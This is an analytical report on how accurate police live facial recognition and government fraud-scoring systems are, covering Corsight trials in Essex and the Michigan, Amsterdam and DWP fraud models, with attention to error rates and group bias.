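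The US Department of Homeland Security tested the software in busier conditions, with cameras of varying quality. According to Jennings, the software identified 99.8 per cent of people overall and more than 99.3 per cent in every skin tone group. The overall rate is almost twice the rate researchers later measured in Essex.

NIST's results for database searches also need careful interpretation. The ACLU of Missouri, a civil liberties group, points out that NIST counts a search as successful if the right person appears anywhere among the results. Police may get a list of hundreds of faces and pick the wrong one. Tests on stored photographs also can't assess a force's own cameras, the quality of its watchlist or the judgement of its operators.

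### 89 per cent on video, 51 per cent in Chelmsford

The National Physical Laboratory tested Apollo 4, a version of the software, on video it already had from five police deployments in 2022. The Cambridge researchers Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey used a live deployment instead. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the system correctly identified 50.7 per cent of the people on the watchlist at a threshold of 55.

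| | National Physical Laboratory | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Place and date | London and Cardiff, July and August 2022 | Chelmsford, February 2025 |
| Participants | 401 extras and police cadets | 188 actors |
| Size of test | 3,988 passes | 2,251 observations |
| Running of software | On saved video | Live, during a deployment |
| Sensitivity at threshold 55 | 89.3% | 50.7% |

Chance cannot explain the 39-point gap. Even if each actor had set off an alert on every pass or on none, so that the Cambridge test amounted to only 188 observations, the margin of error would be about seven points either way, or ten if only half the actors were on the watchlist. A difference in threshold cannot explain the gap either, because both tests used the same one, and the laboratory measured 83 per cent sensitivity even at a threshold of 63.

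The result does vary with the place and the day. On Oxford Street the laboratory measured 84 per cent on 7 July and 91 per cent a week later, and at Piccadilly Circus it measured 93 per cent on 28 July. All three days were bright and sunny, and the software and the instructions to participants were the same. A February deployment could well do worse, because the light is weaker and people wear hoods and scarves. But a nine-point spread in summer gives little indication of whether winter conditions could lower the result by another 30 points.

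The laboratory also had very good photographs to match against. Staff took them on the same day as the walks, with even lighting, a plain background and each person looking straight at the camera, and retook any that fell short of the police standard. An ordinary Essex watchlist may include custody photographs that are several years old and pictures from relatives of missing people. The difference in photographs is a good reason to expect lower sensitivity in everyday use than in the laboratory's test, but it would explain the Cambridge result only if the actors' photographs were also worse than the laboratory's.

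Other explanations are conjecture. The laboratory told participants not to look down at their phones, which probably helped. Two cameras covered the area, and the Essex cameras may have had a poorer view. Software may also have more time to process each face in saved video than in live video of a crowd. Jennings dates the laboratory's testing to May 2025, three months after the Chelmsford trial, so Corsight may have changed the software in between.

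A small check of deployment footage by Essex Police suggests that raising the threshold may lose a larger share of matches there than in the laboratory's test. In October 2024 the system scanned 39,401 faces in Southend and raised five alerts, one of them false. Staff later reran the video at a threshold of 40 and found four more apparent matches. If all four were genuine, the system had missed half of the eight listed people it could have found at the lower threshold. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 40 to 55 lost about one match in 16.

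However, staff could not be sure that the four were genuine matches. At the laboratory's rates, the system would produce about eight false alerts in such a crowd with a threshold of 40 and that day's watchlist of 1,322 faces, so all four could have been lookalikes.

ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record that in November 2025 the force's data ethics committee advised it to bring the two teams together to work out why their results differed. Essex Police's later account, *Live Facial Recognition*, says that both studies found a high level of performance and that conditions affected the results, but does not explain the gap. A useful test would be to run video from Chelmsford through the software offline. If sensitivity stayed near 50 per cent, live processing could not be the main cause. If it rose sharply, live processing would be the first explanation to investigate.

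### Whom the system finds and whom it mistakes

Both teams found that the system recognised Black men best. In the laboratory's test, sensitivity at a threshold of 55 was 94.3 per cent for Black men and 86.5 per cent for white men. The Cambridge team found that the system correctly identified about ten more Black people than white people in every 100, according to Jennings, and did better with men than with women.

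The studies are closer on ethnicity than their conclusions suggest. The Cambridge researchers called the ethnic difference statistically significant, and the laboratory did not. The laboratory tested six combinations of ethnicity and sex together and found that chance could produce differences of that size about 15 per cent of the time. The gap between Black and white men was about three times its standard error, which would have counted as significant if the laboratory had set out to compare only those two groups. However, more Black participants walked past the cameras on 28 July, the day with the best results, and the laboratory says this contributed to the differences between groups.

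Bland told Wilding and Booth that an offender walking past the Essex cameras was more likely to be identified if Black, and that this warranted further investigation. This higher sensitivity is a different problem from the usual worry in public debate, which is that face recognition will wrongly match Black people more often. The cause may be that Corsight trained the software too heavily on Black faces, but nobody has confirmed this.

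The force says its own records show no ethnic disparity in the stops and arrests that follow an alert. The Cambridge finding concerns who sets off an alert, so those records don't address it. To check the finding in the field, the force would need to compare the ethnic make-up of its watchlists with that of its alerts, but it doesn't normally collect demographic data on watchlists.

The evidence on false matches is much thinner. The laboratory's headline rate, one false alert in 5,700 faces at a threshold of 55, is for a watchlist of 18,000. The laboratory used a list of 180,000 to produce enough errors to study, then divided the rate by ten. Even the longer list produced only seven false alerts, from three people. The group averages imply that one Black woman accounted for five of the seven, on about half of her ten passes.

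An average of 1 in 5,700 therefore describes individual risk poorly. Most people will never resemble anyone on the list closely enough to set off an alert, while a few may set off alerts repeatedly. For the same reason, the average could easily have been much higher or lower with a different 401 people. Its standard error is about three quarters of the rate.

Differences between groups are clearer at lower thresholds, where there are more errors. At a threshold of 50, with the full list of 180,000, the false positive rate was 2.67 per cent for Black women and zero for white people. At 40, it was 10.24 per cent for Black women and 0.24 per cent for white women. With a list of 18,000, the laboratory judged the system inequitable at 50 because the rate for Black women would exceed the guideline of 1 in 1,000. It judged the system equitable at 55, but seven alerts are too few to reveal a difference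 between groups unless it is very large.

The Cambridge team recorded six false matches. Four involved Black participants, who made up 23.8 per cent of the observations, according to a quotation in Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. If the six were independent, the chance of at least four involving Black people would be about 3 per cent. But they may not have been, since one person can cause several false matches. The researchers called the finding suggestive but not conclusive, which seems right.

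The tests at 55 were too small to show whether the software misidentifies some groups more than others, so the force's account is more reassuring than this evidence allows. Jennings reports that the Cambridge team found no disparity in incorrect identifications, and Essex Police say neither study found that the software disproportionately misidentifies people.

### A borrowed threshold and two reasons for a pause

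In an earlier impact assessment, Essex Police said they would set the threshold at "0.6 or above" so that false positive rates would be fair across groups. The campaign group Big Brother Watch noticed that the figure came from the National Physical Laboratory's test of NeoFace, the NEC product that the Metropolitan and South Wales forces use. Different companies' products score on different scales, so the test was no evidence that the same threshold would be fair on Corsight's product.

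The force used a threshold of 55. Before that, in July 2024, it had tried the system on police officers of different ages and ethnic groups and concluded that even 45 was safe, because there were no false alerts. This was weak evidence because, at the laboratory's rates, the system would produce only one false alert in 8,300 faces with a threshold of 45 and a list of 1,800. A trial with a group of officers would almost certainly produce none, whether or not the system treated people fairly.

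Essex Police stopped deployments on 26 August 2025 and have given two reasons. In its account of the studies, the force says the pause followed the Cambridge findings. Jennings also links it to three false alerts between 18 and 26 August. Both may have contributed. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said only that the force had identified "potential accuracy and bias risks".

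Essex Police blame poor watchlist photographs for all four false alerts recorded before the pause, but the details Jennings gives don't fully support this. One August photograph was a tiny file that the system should have rejected, and the force blames the October 2024 error on a thumbnail. But Jennings says that another August photograph was of reasonable quality and that the person who was stopped looked very similar.

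The remaining photograph was a large file showing a missing child from the side. The person officers stopped scored 75.46 against it, although no false alert in the laboratory test had scored above 61. The test's participants had all faced the camera for their photographs, and its other watchlist images were custody photographs. The test therefore probably contained few pictures like the one that caused the highest-scoring recorded mistake in Essex.

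Corsight changed the software so that it rejects watchlist photographs with faces less than 100 pixels wide and waits for a slightly larger live image before comparing faces. The company also said it had reduced the difference in sensitivity between groups. The force kept the threshold at 55, although the Cambridge researchers had suggested lowering it.

Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, told the force that a threshold of 51 would identify 1.7 per cent more people, but that this might not justify a rise of 0.23 per cent in false alarms. The 0.23 per cent figure matches the laboratory's results for a watchlist of 180,000 faces. With a watchlist of about 2,000, the increase would be closer to 0.0026 per cent, or one extra false alert for every 39,000 people. The benefit may also be larger than 1.7 points if real conditions in Essex resemble the Cambridge trial. The case for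 staying at 55 is therefore weaker than it appears from Taylor's figures, though a force may reasonably decide that even one extra wrongful stop is too many.

### Fewer false alerts than the tests predict

Deployments resumed in April 2026. In the first 22, the system scanned 353,000 faces and raised 173 alerts, leading to 143 interventions and 57 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, which relies on a company announcement. With a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory's rate would predict about 62 false alerts:

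353,000 / 5,700 ≈ 62

With a watchlist of 1,800 it would predict about six. The lists that Essex Police have published since resuming contain between 1,872 and 2,645 faces, for which it would predict seven or eight, but the force reported none.

This could partly be luck. If the true rate were one standard error below the laboratory's estimate, about two false alerts would be expected, and seeing none would not be surprising. But there were also fewer false alerts than expected before the pause. Jennings reports four among 2,586,230 faces, with an average watchlist of 2,000. At the laboratory's rate, there would have been about 50.

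One likely reason is the ethnic make-up of the crowd. About 28 per cent of the laboratory's participants were Black and 24 per cent were Asian, much higher shares than in mostly white Essex. At a threshold of 45, the laboratory found a false positive rate of 1.2 per cent across all participants but 0.12 per cent for white participants. The same software should therefore raise fewer false alerts in Southend than in the laboratory's test, even if its error rate for each ethnic group is the same in both places.

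Essex's count of faces may also be too high. Its deployments before the pause averaged 34,000 faces, and the one in Southend in October 2024 recorded 39,401. The laboratory estimated crowds of 24,000 to 38,000 over seven or eight hours on Oxford Street, one of London's busiest shopping streets. The Essex system may be counting some people several times. The laboratory found such repeats when someone briefly disappeared from view or passed two cameras, and it merged them before calculating its rates.

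The force's other published figures are hard to trust. Its website gives the total before the pause as "more than 108,000" faces. That cannot be right, because the force had already reported 383,356 by early 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025). The website also equates a false alert rate of "less than 0.2%" with fewer than one in 57,000 faces, but 0.2 per cent is one in 500.

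The way police classify alerts could hide some errors. Essex Police define a "true alert" as one where the live image and the watchlist photograph show the same person, and a "confirmed true alert" as one where officers have spoken to the person and established this. Of the 173 alerts, 143 led to an intervention. Some of the other 30 people may have walked away before officers reached them, and a convincing lookalike among them could count as a true alert. If all 30 of those alerts were wrong and the other 143 were right, precision would be 83 per cent instead of 100.

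That is an extreme assumption, but only eight mistakes among the 30 would be enough to match the laboratory's prediction. The published results also include a deployment with one "incorrect intervention" and no incorrect alerts. Officers may have stopped the wrong person after a correct alert, or someone may have filled in the wrong box.

Deployment results are even less informative about misses, because the published record would be the same whether the system missed few listed people or many. The 173 correct alerts imply about 21 misses if the system recognises 89.3 per cent of listed people who pass, as in the laboratory's test, and about 168 if it recognises 50.7 per cent.

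### London and South Wales

The Metropolitan Police ran ten trial deployments between 2016 and 2019. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, University of Essex researchers whom the force invited to observe, could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. The 81 per cent error rate in the 2019 dispute treats all 34 unconfirmed matches as wrong, much as critics of ShotSpotter sometimes treat unconfirmed alerts. The force's rival figure, 0.1 per cent, was a share of all the faces scanned.

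The two calculations give opposite impressions of the trials, but both show that performance has improved. By 2024–25, errors had fallen from 81 to about 0.5 per cent of alerts and from 0.1 to 0.0003 per cent of faces. University researchers judged the early matches and the force itself counts the recent ones, but a more than hundredfold drop on both measures is hard to dismiss. Statewatch is critical of police surveillance, but its *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* accepts that objections based on inaccuracy will become less convincing as the technology improves.

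The force now uses live face recognition routinely. Deployments in London between January 2024 and September 2025 led to more than 1,300 arrests, according to Home Office figures that Wilding and Booth quote. Even when errors are rare, they can still distress the people misidentified. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime whom police stopped after a false match in 2024, described the stop as intimidating and aggressive.

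Garbett (2026) argues in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that the force uses the system disproportionately against Black people and mainly to make arrests for theft. The police could use the system this way even if it never made a mistake, because they decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to park the vans.

South Wales Police ran 69 trials between 2017 and 2020. Cardiff University researchers evaluated them but could not quantify any effect on crime prevention, according to Computer Weekly. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’* contrasts the London trials, in which police looked for people who were actually wanted, with controlled tests on volunteers. Only a test on known volunteers can measure sensitivity, though a search for wanted people can lead to arrests on the day. The two forces later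 let the National Physical Laboratory place volunteers in the crowd, and the laboratory used video from those deployments to test Corsight's software.

### Searches of stored images

Police also use face recognition after a crime, to compare a picture from a security camera or a phone with a database of custody photographs. Mistakes are more likely in such a search than in a live deployment, because the picture may be blurred or taken from above and the database is usually much larger than a street watchlist. If the offender isn't in the database, any face the software returns belongs to someone else.

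The scaling rule from the live tests gives a rough idea of how much the size of the list matters. At a threshold of 55, Corsight's software would wrongly match about 1 in 57,000 people against a list of 1,800. By the same rule, it would wrongly match about 1 in 57 against 1.8 million photographs. Real searches use other software and settings, so this is only an illustration.

In December 2025 the Home Office disclosed that searches of the Police National Database, which British forces share, were more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in their results, including Black and Asian people (The Telegraph, *Facial recognition cameras ‘more likely to wrongly flag black and Asian people’*, 2025). The finding concerned database searches, rather than the cameras mentioned in the headline, and a different algorithm from the one in Essex. It is therefore not evidence for or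 against bias in Corsight's live system.

An officer has more time to check a result from a database than an alert on the street, but the extra time helps only if someone looks for evidence that the match is wrong. After a false match, police in the United States held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking, although she was eight months pregnant and security footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Hers is one of at least nine wrongful arrests involving face recognition errors documented in the country by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

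Wilding and Booth report that British police arrested a man for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. The case came to light in February 2026.

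## How often do fraud-scoring systems flag people who did nothing wrong?

Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that its computer system had made or started, and reversed 70 per cent of them. Few agencies have checked their findings so thoroughly, and for most fraud-scoring systems nobody has published how often they flag innocent people. The rate also depends on who counts as innocent, because many people who are overpaid benefits made an honest mistake on a form.

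### Rules, matches and scores

Agencies have three main ways to pick out suspicious claims. A fixed rule applies one test to every claim, for example whether someone earned wages in a week when they drew unemployment benefit. Data matching compares two sets of records, such as benefit claims and employers' wage reports, and flags people whose entries disagree. A learned risk score, produced by a model trained on past cases, measures how closely a new claim resembles those that investigators found to be wrong.

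Rules, data matching and risk scores fail in different ways. A bad rule makes the same mistake in every case it covers, so correcting it can clear thousands of people. Data matching depends on complete records, because a missing entry can look the same as a concealed one. A risk score only estimates the odds of fraud, so it will flag some innocent people even when the model works as intended.

The consequences of a flag matter more to the person flagged than the method behind it, and an error rate that is tolerable at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) would be indefensible in Michigan's system. At the DWP, staff review requests for advance payments that receive a high score, and people whose requests they then approve typically wait one extra day. In Michigan, a flag could lead to a bill for five times the benefits received without any employee looking at the case.

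### How Michigan turned mismatches into fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) replaced a 30-year-old mainframe in October 2013 and cost over $44 million. According to Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, the agency wanted to pay only people who deserved benefits, handle claims faster, and save money by cutting more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff. It soon declared the system a success, saying the project had come in on time and under budget and had uncovered fraud the old system missed.

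None of this was a claim about accuracy. The number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold, but a system that accused people at random could have produced the same rise. The agency's income from penalties grew from around $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year, but that figure would also rise whenever someone falsely accused paid a penalty.

The agency has not released details of how MiDAS worked, but Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reconstructs the process from court documents and interviews with claimants' lawyers. The system searched up to six years of records for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' reports. It then applied two rules that caused much of the harm.

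The first rule spread wages evenly over a quarter. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in 2015 before his employer laid him off in early February, and he then claimed benefits. The agency divided his earnings by the 13 weeks of the quarter, got $723.62 a week, and concluded that he had been working while he claimed. Anyone who lost a job partway through a quarter and honestly reported it could fail this test.

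Under the second rule, the employer's account was accepted in any dispute. Carmelita Colvin's employer reported that she had quit, which would have made her ineligible, while Colvin understood that the cleaning company had let her go. The agency billed her more than $13,000. When the employer finally testified in late 2019, she acknowledged relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers.

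After finding a mismatch, MiDAS sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. It then posted a letter with the finding, which the claimant had 30 days to appeal. The agency could then take money from wages and tax refunds. People who had stopped claiming benefits had little reason to check the account, and many had moved before the letter arrived. Teddy Broe, one of the claimants in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), missed the notices for this reason and lost his tax refunds in May 2015. The agency withdrew its finding that November.

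Replying to an accusation on time did not always help. Grant Bauserman promptly protested a $19,910 bill, but the agency seized his tax refund before it reviewed his evidence and declared its findings void. Some replies never reached MiDAS because it could not read documents that staff had scanned into a separate archive. Administrative judges were already blaming false findings on the system's missing information in April and July 2014, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, but the agency let MiDAS issue findings without staff involvement until August 2015.

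Kohl reports in *Automated Stategraft* that the company that built MiDAS said the system worked as the state intended. This may well be true of the wage rule, which the agency's own staff also applied.

### Where 93, 85 and 44 per cent come from

The agency re-examined its findings in stages and published several error rates, which later accounts often mix up.

| Review | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
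|---|---|---|
| 2016, first batch | 22,427 | 93% |
| August 2017, fully automated | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| August 2017, both groups together | 62,784 | 70% |

In the first batch, 20,965 of the 22,427 cases turned out not to be fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The later figures are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) gives the overall total of 43,928 reversals.

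The 93 and 85 per cent figures are compatible. The first batch seems to have consisted of fully automated cases, so it should be part of the 40,195. If 85 per cent of those were reversed, that makes about 34,200 reversals, including 20,965 from the first batch. The other 17,800 or so cases must then account for about 13,200 reversals, a rate of 74 per cent. The first batch therefore had a higher reversal rate than the rest, perhaps because the agency began with the weakest findings. It was not a random sample, so its 93 per cent rate should not be applied to every finding. Kohl makes this mistake when she gives that error rate for more than 60,000 determinations.

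Writers also confuse the number of cases with the number of people. Charette writes that more than 34,000 people were wrongly accused, but that figure matches the number of automated cases that were reversed. The 62,784 cases involved 49,910 people. If reversals were spread evenly among those people, about 35,000 had at least one finding overturned, a little below the 40,000 that many articles give.

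The agency says that in most of the cases it reversed, people had been overpaid but had not meant to defraud anyone. If "most" means more than half, then more than 65 per cent of all the reviewed cases involved an overpayment, counting the 30 per cent that the agency upheld and over half of the 70 per cent that it reversed. MiDAS may have correctly identified overpayments roughly two times in three, but it was right about fraud less than one time in three. The agency had an interest in presenting its mistakes this way, but the distinction matters because a letter asking about an overpayment would have been reasonable in many cases where a fraud penalty was not.

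The reversal rates could also overstate or understate how often the agency was wrong. Some reversals meant only that the agency could no longer prove its case. According to an interim release, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging of quarterly wages, so reviewers reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not. Some of those claimants may have worked while claiming benefits. The rates could also be too low, because the agency was reviewing its own decisions and claimants who never answered could not supply the evidence that would have cleared them. The review also left out 4,955 cases that people had already settled by appeal.

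### Did human review halve the errors?

Findings with some staff involvement were reversed about half as often as fully automated ones. These figures are not enough to conclude that involving staff would have prevented half the errors.

The agency did not assign cases to staff at random. MiDAS started all of them and referred some to investigators, and those cases may have been stronger or different from the start. The figures also cover only cases that ended in a fraud penalty. Flags that investigators dismissed are not among the 22,589, so the comparison leaves out the errors that human review is supposed to prevent. The comparison could therefore make human review look better or worse than it was.

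In the comparison, more than two in five of the findings with human involvement still failed. The interim release helps to explain why. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with staff involvement and reversed 47.5 per cent, and 72 per cent of the reversals came from averaging quarterly wages. Without those reversals, the rate would have been about 13 per cent. Investigators had accepted the same faulty calculation as the software, presumably because it was agency policy. Another 15 per cent of the reversals came after staff reached the claimant and learned something new, which they might have learned by phoning before imposing the penalty.

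Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding $20.8 million. In 2022 the state's supreme court ruled that claimants could sue for damages. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that about 3,000 of them shared a $20 million settlement in January 2024. Kohl says the agency was still collecting from some people who had missed the deadline to appeal.

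### Amsterdam's tested model

In 2019, Amsterdam began developing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate, a decision normally made by caseworkers. Investigators could ask flagged applicants for bank statements, summon them or visit their homes, but a flag did not automatically lead to rejection. According to the city's figures, more than half of its existing investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

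The model gave each applicant a risk score from 15 pieces of information, such as their assets and earlier benefit claims, and flagged scores above 0.56. The city left out nationality, gender and age. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and then tried it on real applications from 2021 and 2022, which staff re-investigated without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

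| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who merited no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Whether this model was biased against non-Dutch applicants depends on which measure in the table you use. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be correct, but non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were also much more likely to be flagged. Both can be true because investigators judged a larger share of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating (about 60 per cent against 47 per cent, calculated from the table). When such shares differ between groups, adjusting a model to equalise one of these measures generally makes another less equal.

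The city chose to equalise the third row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It retrained the model, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more weight to Western ones, and the gap almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The City of Amsterdam said in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch algorithm register, that the model chose applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

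In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. Lighthouse Reports found that it flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others.

The extra flags were predictable. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of ordinary cases. If 7 per cent of applications merited investigation and the first model's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 27 per cent of Dutch applicants and 45 per cent of others, and only about one flag in ten would be right. These figures show how unsuitable a threshold can become when far fewer cases merit investigation than in the training data, but they don't estimate the pilot's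 results, because the city used a retrained model there. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low.

The new bias is harder to explain, and may partly be chance. Suppose half of the pilot's 1,600 applications came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of those. If it wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, that would mean about 120 wrong flags for women and 98 for men. Chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in nine, so the pilot was too small to establish whether the model was fair.

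The City of Amsterdam gives a more favourable account of the pilot, saying that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts may differ partly because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there was no comparison group from the same months. Lighthouse Reports also relied on the city to run its tests, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

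Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. The project's managers had wanted about another year of testing. Applications went back to caseworkers, whose choices the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy, but it avoided years of using an unproven model on every applicant.

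### Three times better than what?

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses one machine-learning model on a large scale. It scores requests for advances, which are loans people can get before their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, reports that the model is 2.9 times more effective at finding fraud than a random sample. That figure doesn't give the model's precision or sensitivity.

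To calculate it, the department compares the share of high-risk requests that staff refuse with the share they refuse in a control sample. The published description is confusing. It says that the control sample combines low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that meant half of each, and staff refused a share h of high-risk requests and a share l of low-risk ones, the ratio would be:

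h / ((h + l) / 2) = 2h / (h + l)

This ratio cannot exceed 2, even if staff refuse no low-risk requests. To get 2.9, the department must have sampled both groups at the same rate or weighted the results to reflect the real mix. The precision of the model's flags is then 2.9 times the base rate, so about 3 flags in 100 are right if 1 per cent of requests are fraudulent, and 29 in 100 are right if 10 per cent are.

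The department's other statistics suggest a rough ceiling on the share of the model's flags that were right. It paid £0.8 billion in advances in 2024–25 and estimates that fraud and error came to between nothing and £60 million, or at most 7.5 per cent. If staff refused a similar share of requests in the control sample, at most about 22 per cent of the model's flags were right, which is 2.9 times 7.5 per cent. This is only a guide, since the £60 million covers money that got past the checks and the calculation treats a share of money as a share of requests. The department must know the true refusal rate in the control sample, because it needs that rate to calculate the 2.9 figure. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its transparency record of December 2025, repeats the claim of "around 3 times" and withholds the number of requests the model refers.

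In the fairness assessment, people aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to have their requests referred, but each referral was 0.58 times as likely to be correct. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be referred, and their referrals were correct about equally often. A non-UK national was therefore more than twice as likely to be referred wrongly, so the model would fail Amsterdam's test of an equal burden. The department said it would retrain the model. The IMA (2026), which monitors EU citizens' rights in Britain, received assurances that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor, but a model can still flag one nationality more often if it uses other information that differs between groups.

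The department also credits the model with helping to more than halve advances fraud, but other controls probably account for most of the fall. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter from the department's top official, Schofield (2025) says that staff had rejected about 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, directly saving less than £5 million. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending, had earlier put fraud at around 100,000 advances in 18 months. At that rate there would have been 200,000 in three years, and the model's rejections amount to 3.5 per cent of that number. In July 2026 the department sent the committee a further letter on the subject, *Universal Credit advances model effectiveness assessment* (DWP, 2026).

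The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores every housing benefit recipient and sends those with high scores for a review. It justified the scheme with a pilot in which two out of three high-risk cases were receiving the wrong amount, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). Over the next three years of use, about two thirds of the people flagged were receiving the right amount. The campaign group puts the cost of those unnecessary reviews at £4.4 million. Even a correct flag shows only that the award was wrong, which can result from an innocent error.

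### Savings without an accuracy figure

Agencies publish savings figures more often than error rates. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that DWP planned to spend about £70 million over three years on advanced analytics and had piloted further models for claims involving housing, savings, self-employment and people living together. The department forecast that the programme would save more than £1 billion, but a savings forecast contains no accuracy claim for an auditor to test.

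A programme can also save more than forecast while finding fewer errors than expected. In Targeted Case Review, DWP staff and contractors check existing Universal Credit claims. NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that they had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025 and saved an estimated £581 million, 11 per cent more than planned. Yet the share of reviewed claims that were incorrect was lower than the department had expected, so more people than planned had a correct claim reviewed, which the savings figure alone does not show.

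Overall fraud figures do not show whether a particular system works either. DWP estimates that Universal Credit overpayments fell from 12.4 to 9.7 per cent of spending between 2023–24 and 2024–25, but many things besides its models changed in that year. NAO's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026) records that fraud and error remained high enough in 2025–26 for the auditor to qualify his opinion on the accounts again.

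In 2025 HM Revenue and Customs, the UK tax authority, compared child benefit claims with travel records and stopped payments to thousands of families who seemed to have left the country for good, before anyone checked the matches. A family with no recorded return may have emigrated, or may have come home by a route that left no record, as some families from Northern Ireland did by flying to Dublin and crossing the land border. Families whose payments were stopped had to prove that they still lived in the UK, much as Michigan's claimants had to disprove fraud. The government had promoted the checks with a forecast of savings.

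### The people nobody checks

All these figures cover only people a system flagged. Agencies rarely investigate anyone else, so misses are as hard to count here as in live face recognition.

Suppose a system flags 500 of 10,000 claims and investigators find 200 frauds among them. Its precision is 40 per cent. If 1 per cent of the 9,500 unflagged claims are fraudulent, the system missed 95 frauds and its sensitivity is 68 per cent. If 5 per cent are fraudulent, it missed 475 and its sensitivity is 30 per cent.

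Agencies can address this by investigating a random sample of unflagged claims, but the sample must be fairly large. If investigators checked 300 and found three frauds, the true fraud rate among unflagged claims could plausibly be between 0.2 and 2.9 per cent, and the system's sensitivity between about 42 and 91 per cent. Agencies may be reluctant to spend staff time on hundreds of claims that are almost all honest, and the people checked may reasonably object.

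Missed cases sometimes come to light in other ways. Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reports that Michigan's unemployment agency paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, including some from people in prison. The state had falsely accused tens of thousands of people in 2013–15, yet it still lacked a system that reliably caught improper claims.

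The lack of checks also affects learned models, because they are trained on past investigations. If caseworkers rarely investigated a certain kind of applicant, the model has few examples of that group's errors. If caseworkers wrongly judged one group more harshly, the model can learn to do the same. A test that uses the same caseworkers' verdicts as ground truth will then count the model's unfair flags as correct.

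A finding of fraud can also depend on the flag itself. In Michigan, a mismatch was treated as fraud unless the claimant objected in time, so the number of fraud findings was a poor measure of how much fraud there was. The effect can be subtler when staff make the decision. An investigator who knows that a computer has rated someone high-risk may search harder or read an ambiguous bank statement less generously. If this leads to a refusal, the refusal is then counted as proof that the rating was right.

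DWP sensibly mixes some low-risk requests for advances in with the high-risk ones, and does not tell staff the score or that the model made the referral, so their verdicts should not depend on the score. Staff can still be wrong, and a refusal is not proof of fraud. Schofield also says that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent, so the control sample of low-risk requests may be too small to measure this. With the refusal rate and the number of requests for each group, outsiders could estimate how often the model flags honest people and how much fraud it misses.

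## What do platforms' accuracy rates for automated moderation leave out?

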